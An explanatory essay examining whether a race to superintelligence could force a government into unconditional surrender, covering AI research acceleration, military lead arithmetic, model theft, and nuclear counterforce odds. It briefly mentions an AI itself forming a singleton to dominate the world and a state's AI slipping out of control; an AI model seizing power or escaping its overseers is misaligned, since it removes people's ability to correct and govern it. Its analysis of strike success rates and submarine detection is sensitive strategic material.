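# Could a race to superintelligence force a government into unconditional surrender?

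## What does the claim say, and what would unconditional surrender mean here?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No one has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Since at least 2014, some philosophers, AI researchers and company heads have argued that the first state to have it could dominate every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. If they are right, a government that lost the race might have to accept the winner's demands. Discussions of this race are nearly always about the United States, which is ahead, and China. Most of the writers are American, so they tend to imagine an American victory or a Chinese threat, but the argument applies equally whichever country wins.

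The argument usually starts from an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled people. Once AI systems do most AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and ability could rise very fast. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the statistician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. A state a few months ahead when the explosion begins (the leading state) might end up far beyond its rival (the lagging state), which would have to decide how to respond while the gap was still widening.

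Written out in full, the claim is a chain:

1. A state gains a lead in AI.
2. The lead becomes military supremacy.
3. The rival's nuclear deterrent fails or loses its force.
4. The leading state makes a demand.
5. The rival's leaders submit.

The sections below test one link at a time. Any link could fail even if the earlier ones hold, so the whole chain can be much less likely than any single link. Someone who gave each of the five links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). That number is only an illustration, and it would be too low if other routes to the same end skipped a link. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* takes a similar approach to the case for racing China. It separates out the hidden premises, starting with the premise that it is possible at all for some AI technology to give a superpower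 a decisive advantage.

### Threats and nuclear weapons

Deterrence uses a threat to stop a rival from acting, as when the United States promises to defend Japan. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses a threat to make a rival do something or give something up, as the United States would if it threatened North Korea to make it hand over its warheads by the end of the month. In the chain above, the leading state is trying to compel the lagging state, which relies on its nuclear weapons to deter it.

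A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks and burying them in hardened silos. A disarming first strike aims to destroy or disable all of those weapons before anyone can use them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts such a strike as successful if it destroys so many silos, mobile launchers and submarines that the enemy's remaining weapons would no longer deter. In Pimpale's account, a state that could do this to every other nuclear power at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have won a decisive strategic advantage.

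The third link has two versions because a deterrent can stop working in two ways. The weapons can be gone, or they can survive while the threat to fire them no longer persuades anyone or no longer fits what the other side is doing. For example, a government that is losing its independence gradually may never reach a point where launching missiles makes sense.

The lagging state could also mount a preventive attack instead of submitting, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an enemy who is about to strike. Scholars of war have long studied the temptation to attack preventively during power transitions, when a rising state catches up with or overtakes the dominant one.

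### Where the phrase comes from

Franklin Roosevelt gave "unconditional surrender" its modern meaning on 24 January 1943, at the press conference that closed his meeting with Winston Churchill in Casablanca, Morocco. He announced that the Allies would fight until Germany, Italy and Japan surrendered unconditionally. He added that he intended to destroy the philosophies of conquest that governed the enemy peoples, not the peoples themselves. The phrase goes back to the American Civil War, when the Union general Ulysses S. Grant told the Confederate commander of Fort Donelson, in Tennessee, in February 1862 that he would accept no other terms.

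Unconditional surrender here means submission in which the loser obtains no agreed terms and leaves its future to the victor. The victor may still be generous, but if it is not, the loser has no agreement to point to. Germany's commanders signed such a surrender in May 1945, and four weeks later the Allied powers assumed supreme authority over the country. Japan's surrender that August is a less clear case because of the argument over the emperor.

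A surrender requires a demand and someone with the authority to accept it and have the army obey. This makes it different from conquest, since an army can overrun a country without anyone surrendering on its behalf. It also differs from military inferiority. Canada has lived for more than a century beside a neighbour that could easily defeat it, and has kept its own government and laws.

### Degrees of submission

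Governments have yielded to stronger powers many times, but they have almost never given up everything. The steps below run from the smallest concession to the largest.

| Step | What the state gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding one dispute | A single claim or position | France withdrew its expedition from Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898 rather than fight Britain |
| Accepting limits on its AI | The means of catching up | Hypothetical: a lagging state shuts its largest AI projects and admits inspectors |
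| Giving up nuclear weapons | The power to punish an attacker | Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia in the 1990s, in return for security assurances |
| Accepting a change of regime | The government itself | Haiti's military rulers agreed to step down in September 1994, with American troops already in the air |
| Surrendering without terms | Any agreed say over its future | Germany, May 1945 |

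The limits on AI have a partial precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article for the magazine Dialogue, Walker imagines a digital version of this plan, in which a dominant nation with a superintelligent system persuades the others to give up their own AI, ostensibly for global unity.

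How governments responded to one step on this scale is weak evidence of how they would respond to the next. Fashoda was a remote outpost, and France lost nothing it needed to survive. Ukraine never fully controlled the use of the warheads it returned. Haiti could not hurt the United States, yet its rulers still left under an agreement that provided for an amnesty. None of these governments both had a working nuclear arsenal of its own and faced a demand to give up everything. Motives also change along the scale, because a leader loses less by refusing a demand that would take away more, and a desperate response becomes more believable.

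But the steps are not independent, because a state that accepts limits on its AI or hands over its warheads gives up its means of resisting later demands. Even if the leading state sincerely promised to ask for nothing more, nothing would hold it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once the balance of power has shifted in its favour. A leader in the lagging state could therefore see a request for AI inspections as the first step towards unconditional surrender.

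### Who has made the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports that he meant a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get that far ahead of the rest. The leaders of past technological races were typically only a few months to a few years ahead, but he argued that progress might accelerate so sharply that a project starting just behind the leader would still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

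The holder of such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can block any internal or external threat to its supremacy. For Bostrom, the holder could be a company or the AI itself rather than a state, and he thought people with such a lead were less likely to create a singleton than a superintelligence was.

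Grace's summary includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group that keeps one to itself still falls behind a much larger world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. This is a good objection to the idea of a single laboratory taking over, but it is much weaker against a superpower. A country that already produces about a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold jump to match all the others combined.

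The whole chain came close to being tested once, between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Dialogue recounts serious discussion of using that monopoly by building up the arsenal and then threatening a first strike. The United States never tried it, which Walker credits to human scruples. It is far from obvious that the threat would have worked. One reader of Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it.

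Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the military argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He drew on the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours and, by his figures, killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally wide gap, because automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He thought a lead of only months might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion.

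Aschenbrenner also answered the nuclear objection. He thought the leading state could probably destroy a rival's deterrent before it was used, with better sensors to find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage the launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

Yet the Gulf War is an awkward model for surrender. Iraq was badly defeated on the battlefield and had no nuclear weapons, but its government still accepted a ceasefire on stated terms, which required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, until an invasion removed him. On the scale above, one of the most lopsided victories of the twentieth century fell short of regime change. The coalition had not demanded regime change, which illustrates that the fourth link, the demand, is a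 political choice not determined by the balance of forces.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology founder Alexandr Wang distinguished two conditions that are often lumped together as "dominance". With subnuclear dominance, a state is supreme in every contest below the level of nuclear war, but its rival's nuclear arsenal still works. With a strategic monopoly, that arsenal no longer protects the rival. Only a strategic monopoly completes the third link. A state with subnuclear dominance might win a dispute over an island or a shipping lane, but if it demanded the other government's abolition, that government could still destroy its cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that rivals threaten sabotage to keep anyone from reaching a monopoly, an arrangement they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

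Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for several years that democracies must stay ahead. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his 2024 plan for an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, hoping that the threat and the reward would persuade autocracies to stop competing. That would be a large concession, but far from unconditional surrender, because the autocracies would get something in return. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" and "crush China", and argues that it is fundamentally flawed and would damage American security.

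In January 2026, Amodei took a darker view of the military side in *The Adolescence of Technology*, comparing a war between a state with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He was less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He wrote that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who run the arsenal or attack the satellites that detect launches. The deterrent might still hold, but he thought the stakes were too high to count on it. He proposed that the United States and its allies gain predominance and use it to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI.

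By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democracies and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, all without giving up the American lead. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects it would leave projects tied to the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), complained that such language leaves China little reason to negotiate. Two months after the first part, *We Must Pace the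 Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supported talks with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic itself takes the same position in a paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028.

### Dominance without a surrender

Most of these writers describe how one side could become dominant and go no further. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, traces the path in more detail than most: the front-runner interferes with its rivals' AI projects and builds an economic advantage, then an industrial one and eventually a military one, where the path ends. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* mentions coercion and the losers' fear of "permanent subordination", but it mainly discusses what frightened states might do beforehand, including using nuclear weapons. These writers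 mostly don't discuss who would demand surrender, what the demand would contain or why a particular leader would accept it.

Bauschard, who teaches debate, calls Amodei's case an "incomplete link chain". He objects to the early links, asking which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a better model turns into drones without the factories, minerals and trained soldiers that drones require. The later links, from military advantage to surrender, are even less developed. Aschenbrenner comes closest to filling them in when he imagines drone swarms that "threaten instant death for every opposing leader, official, and their families". That threat is at least aimed at the people who would have to decide whether to surrender, but he does not discuss how they would decide, or whether officers with launch authority would obey a leader who gave in.

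One of Amodei's scenarios involves no surrender. He suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which anyone could see what was happening and judge a nuclear response appropriate. This would get around the country's nuclear deterrent without destroying any warheads. The losing government would never receive a demand, and would remain formally independent while it gradually stopped making its own decisions.

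## How could a lead in AI become a military lead?

The second link in the chain, from a lead in AI to military supremacy, has four stages. First, AI speeds up AI research, so the leading state's systems improve faster than its rival's. Second, those systems speed up weapons research. Third, factories turn the designs into equipment. Fourth, armed forces learn to fight with it. The first stage takes place almost entirely inside data centres, but AI cannot speed up the later ones as easily because they need steel, test ranges, trained crews and officials to sign contracts.

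Some people still expect a lead in AI to become a military lead quickly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He also expects robots to take over physical work, after which the economy could grow by tens of per cent a year.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A short lead in AI could become a large gap if AI speeds up research. The size of the gap is the number of months by which the leading state is ahead, multiplied by how much faster AI has made its research. This gives the gap in months of progress at the pace people managed before AI helped them. A state that is 6 months ahead and does research 10 times faster ends up 60 months, or 5 years, ahead. At 50 times faster, the gap is 25 years, about what Aschenbrenner saw between the American-led coalition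 and Iraq in 1991.

| Lead at the start | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The calculation assumes that the leading state reaches some threshold, perhaps AI that can do research by itself, and then progresses at 10 times the normal pace. Its rival continues at the normal pace and reaches the same threshold 6 months later. In those 6 months, the leading state makes 60 months of normal progress. Then the rival speeds up too, and the gap stops growing.

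But the rival is unlikely to be working at the ordinary pace, because it has AI too. If its research runs at 3 times that pace, it covers the missing 6 months in 2, and the leading state, at 10 times the ordinary pace, makes only 20 months of progress in that time. In general, the gap is the lead multiplied by the leading state's speed and divided by the rival's. This calculation can also give too small a gap. A rival with fewer computer chips might cross the threshold but manage only 5 times the ordinary pace against the leader's 10, and it would then fall another 5 months of progress behind every month.

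The lead in calendar time also matters. In the first example, the leading state is 5 years ahead in knowledge, but its rival makes each discovery only 6 months later. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to build. When the leading state receives its first one, the rival will have known how to build it for 18 months. If the rival's factories are as good, it will have its own 6 months later. The leading state would have to use its new weapons quickly or keep accelerating.

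### How fast AI research is going in late 2026

The best outside evidence on the first stage comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

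The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

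The companies also publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. On the first measure, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

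OpenAI's agents are still much better at some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for October. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

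AI also speeds up a whole enterprise less than it speeds up a single activity within it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The median researcher in a company poll in March estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's estimate for the models themselves is a factor of two. These figures come from different months and measure different things, but one would expect this pattern while people still choose the goals and experiments still wait for chips. AI's help with weapons would pass through more stages, and the speed-up could shrink at each one.

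The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the current pace won't last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further and says that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

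These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In their update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress as of July was only about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. Less than three months before the November forecast, the group's most aggressive model put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4 per cent. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The group may be right to update so sharply, since its earlier models evidently underestimated the pace of progress, but a forecast that relies on one heavily redacted study of one company could change back just as fast.

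### The lead itself

Whether a lead in AI becomes a military lead also depends on how far ahead the United States is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The real lead could be longer, because such comparisons use released models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

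The United States has a larger lead over China in hardware than in research talent. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for training and running AI, and China had 15 per cent. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of the world's best.

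A seven-month lead at twice the ordinary pace equals 14 months of ordinary progress, or less if AI is also helping Chinese companies. Armed forces operate with much larger gaps in technology. The US Air Force, for example, still flies B-52 bombers that it received in the early 1960s. Today's lead is therefore far too small to bring military supremacy on its own. The claim that an AI lead could become a military one depends on AI progress accelerating, which has begun at one or two companies but has so far been modest.

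### From a design to a fielded weapon

The time that faster research would save in a weapons programme depends on how much of the programme is research. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with three for research and design and seven for testing, building factories, production and training. This split is invented but not extreme. If AI makes research and design 10 times faster, the programme takes 7.3 years. If it makes them 50 times faster, the programme takes just under 7.1 years. Going from 10 to 50 times, which multiplies the gap by five in the table above, brings the weapon forward by less than three months.

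The atomic bomb shows how quickly a scientific discovery can become a weapon, and how much of the effort can go into production. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. More than 80 per cent of what it spent on the project went on the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the weapon.

AI might also speed up testing and production. Simulations could replace some tests, and robots could work in factories or build new ones. Aschenbrenner argues that a software advantage could become an industrial one in this way. But existing factories would have to make the first robots, and *When AI builds itself* lists chip fabrication and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could slow even AI development. China is also stronger in manufacturing than in AI. It produces close to 30 per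 cent of the world's manufactured goods, roughly twice the American share, so a design that both countries knew would probably reach mass production sooner in China.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, imagines in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. A state would still need factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions" to build them, and thousands more decisions to turn them into something a military can use. The people involved in each decision want different things and know things that others don't. Fearon argues that no amount of intelligence removes this problem, because there are hard limits on how well any procedure can combine what many people know and want into a single course of action. He suggests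 that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that doing so depends mostly on government and society.

A government could get around some of this by letting AI make the decisions, but it would first have to persuade the generals, legislators and contractors who make them now to give them up. That would probably be slow in peacetime, but they might agree quickly in wartime, when a frightened government can push through something like the Manhattan Project.

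In the United States, the most advanced AI systems belong to companies, which can disagree with the military about how to use them. Segal notes that Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran. China has spent the past decade pursuing "military-civil fusion", a policy meant to move technologies such as AI into the armed forces faster.

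Countries have often been slow to adopt new technology, and the inventor has not always gained most from it. Britain put the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany made the best use of them in 1940, against French and British armies that had more tanks. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the German military with adapting its way of fighting to new technology. It compares AI with industrialisation, which transformed national power in waves over several decades. The optimists dispute that AI will follow the same timetable, because AI could help to design its successors, which steam engines did not do.

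### Cyberattacks skip the factory

Software is the main exception to these delays. A new way of breaking into a computer network doesn't have to be manufactured, so whoever finds it can use it the same day. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the first weeks of a project to secure important software, an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that patching them became the slow part. A state that found such flaws first could exploit them before its rival fixed them.

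Fearon accepts that an AI could greatly strengthen ordinary military operations, at least for a while, if it removed every intruder from its own side's networks and disabled the enemy's communications and sensors. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides can penetrate each other's networks, he expects the opposite effect, because commanders who suspect their systems are compromised will be reluctant to start complicated operations.

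Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also identifies cyberattack as the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full range of cyberattacks against Ukraine, yet they have not disabled Ukrainian society. Air-gapping a computer, which means keeping it physically disconnected from outside networks, works against an AI for the same reason it works against a human hacker. This is reassuring about systems that governments have already isolated, but less so about power grids and railways, most of which depend on connected computers. Ukraine's experience is also limited evidence about superintelligence, because Russia's hackers did not have it.

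### Five ways to gain or lose power

Weapons are only one way a country could gain power from AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose from it.

The first is economic growth and productive capacity. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year is almost 14 times larger after a decade, while one that grows by 3 per cent is only a third larger. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* treats this as a separate route to a decisive strategic advantage, one that requires no aggression and breaks no international norms. One of its two arguments is that growth after AGI could be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. If two countries followed the same path but one started a year earlier, the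 ratio between their economies would then widen every year, whereas at a steady growth rate it would stay fixed. The paper sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them.

A model by RAND, an American research organisation, separately tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it, and their hardware. In the model, better technology encourages wider deployment, which gives a country experience it can use to improve its technology further. A state could therefore have the best AI models and still lose ground to a rival that used slightly worse ones throughout its economy.

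The second mechanism is influence over the world's information. A state whose AI systems answer most people's questions could shape what those people believe. Weisiger doubts that this influence would matter much in a conflict. He argues that no message, however well crafted, would persuade soldiers or officials to act against their core interests, and that people who suspect they are reading an enemy's AI propaganda may resist harder.

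The third is new military capabilities. The last two can easily reduce a state's power. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the state's own AI stops doing what the state wants. The other is AGI's political effects at home and abroad. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society and keep cohesion from deteriorating. A government whose citizens have lost their jobs to AI might be richer than its rival but less able to fight a war.

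CNAS also doesn't think that any of the benefits would come automatically. AGI would have to be able to do specific valuable things and do them more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always manage. Air defence already shows why cost matters. A missile that costs several million dollars can reliably shoot down a drone that costs a few tens of thousands, but a country that relies on such missiles may run out of them before its attacker runs out of drones. CNAS also warns that AGI may arrive gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so neither government might know who was ahead. The leading country would struggle to base an ultimatum on a lead that its own officials disputed.

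### How much the first mover gains in war

Weisiger's main argument is that even an army with AGI would find war difficult. He distinguishes between two advantages it might have, better decisions and faster ones.

Better decisions help less than they seem to, because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. In game theory, a player who chooses partly at random, as in rock, paper, scissors, is using a mixed strategy, and even a perfect opponent cannot beat them every time. Germany's attack on France in 1940 succeeded because the Allies misread where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. AGI might have found the best plan available, but the plan would still have been risky. Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit. He could still be right, since the success rates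 in OpenAI's figures for October range from 25 to 79 per cent by type of task.

Speed could matter more, because drone swarms that react faster than people might break through defences that would stop a human army. But in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting over roads and positions. Anything that gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target, and so many weapons are firing that few systems survive for long. The army with AGI would constantly need replacements, and its rate of production would limit what it could do. Fearon adds that better sensors and targeting probably help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground.

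This argument is persuasive for a gap of a year or two. Both sides in Ukraine have modern industries and foreign suppliers, and each can copy the other within months. The argument is much less persuasive for a gap of 25 years. Iraq had no time to develop countermeasures in 1991, and Weisiger cites the later Iraq war as proof that an unprepared army should not fight a conventional war against an elite one. He expects the gap between armies with AI and those without it to widen further. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree largely about how big the gap could become before the lagging state catches up, which depends on the arithmetic and on how quickly factories can keep up.

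Weisiger also argues that winning battles is only part of making another country comply, even when the gap between the two sides is very large. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the form of government it wanted.

### How a lead leaks

All of these calculations assume that the leading state can keep its advances to itself, which has often been hard. The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of an American design that spies had passed on.

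AI may be easier to steal than a bomb. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights too. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

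A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into a data centre. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes campaigns by Chinese developers to distil American models without permission, which has allowed them to improve faster than their limited supply of chips would otherwise permit. A company can make distillation harder by keeping its best model for internal use. That protects its research lead, but the lead turns into power more slowly because the armed forces and the wider economy can't use the model.

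Chinese companies currently release increasingly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs closed. The releases give the United States little that it lacks, but they allow other countries to keep up with China's published models. A leading state that hoped to dominate everyone would therefore face many moderately capable rivals as well as one strong one.

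A country that steals or copies an AI model still needs the hardware to run it. If China obtained the best American model tomorrow, it could run about one fifth as many copies as the United States, assuming the two countries still had the shares of computing power that Segal gives for May 2025. China would catch up in knowledge at once, but with fewer copies running it would then start to fall behind again. This is why American analysts argue so much about chips. President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, a decision that Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS say threatens one of the main advantages of American AI. Egan and another colleague, Michelle Nie, want Washington to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips, because a shortage of machines would limit China's own chip production for years.

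## Could AI destroy or disable a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A country with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its forces, so even a country that is losing badly can do terrible damage to the winner. A leading state with far better drones, factories and software would still face this danger as long as some of its rival's missiles worked, and the rival would have little reason to surrender.

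Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds it first. A country that lost the race might lose proxy wars and influence abroad, but it could still protect its own territory as long as deterrence held. If deterrence failed, the winner could "dictate terms" to everyone else. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

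An attacker could try to destroy the weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot the missiles down after launch. Silos are the easiest targets to locate because they never move. Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. Submarines and mobile launchers are much harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first.

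### How few failures an attacker could afford

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear targets, counting each silo, mobile launcher and submarine as one, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, independently of the others. On average 3 targets survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.965 per cent against each target, or one failure in roughly 2,850 attempts.

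| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |

The success rate for each target has to cover finding it, reaching it in time and hitting it with a working weapon. An attacker that finds 99 per cent of the targets and destroys 99 per cent of those it finds destroys only 98 per cent of them overall, which leaves 6 targets intact on average.

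Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave Russia or China able to do unacceptable damage (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). Russia has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed, so 5 per cent would be about 85. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

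*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the gain from a first strike must be to make it worthwhile. The gain must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of mounting the strike. Ignoring I, the gain must exceed 19 times the damage if the chance of success is 5 per cent, but only a ninth of the damage if it is 90 per cent. The formula counts any retaliation as the full D, so it overstates the gain needed for a strike that would leave the rival with one missile. The paper argues that this reasoning does not apply to a race to AGI, but only because it assumes the winner would dominate so completely that no second strike would be possible.

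The table assumes that failures are independent, which they probably would not be. Suppose every failure had one shared cause, such as a trick with a 1 per cent chance of fooling the attacker's whole satellite network. Each target would still have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and 3 would still survive on average. But the attacker would now have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every target and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none.

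Linked outcomes can also favour the defender. If the defender always hid 3 of its 300 targets and lost the rest, the attacker would again destroy 99 per cent on average, but it could never destroy them all. Britain and France each try to keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times for this reason. The attacker also has to allow for shared causes of failure that its estimates leave out. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has fooled the attacker's whole system, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however high the estimate for each target.

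### Finding submarines

A submarine is usually fairly defenceless once an enemy knows where it is, according to *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026). Winter-Levy gives three reasons why enemies rarely find one: the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are extremely quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

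AI could help find submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors and picking out faint signals that people would miss. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines large constellations of satellites scanning the oceans. Some would use radar to look for the wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface, and others would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. He writes that lidar at certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface.

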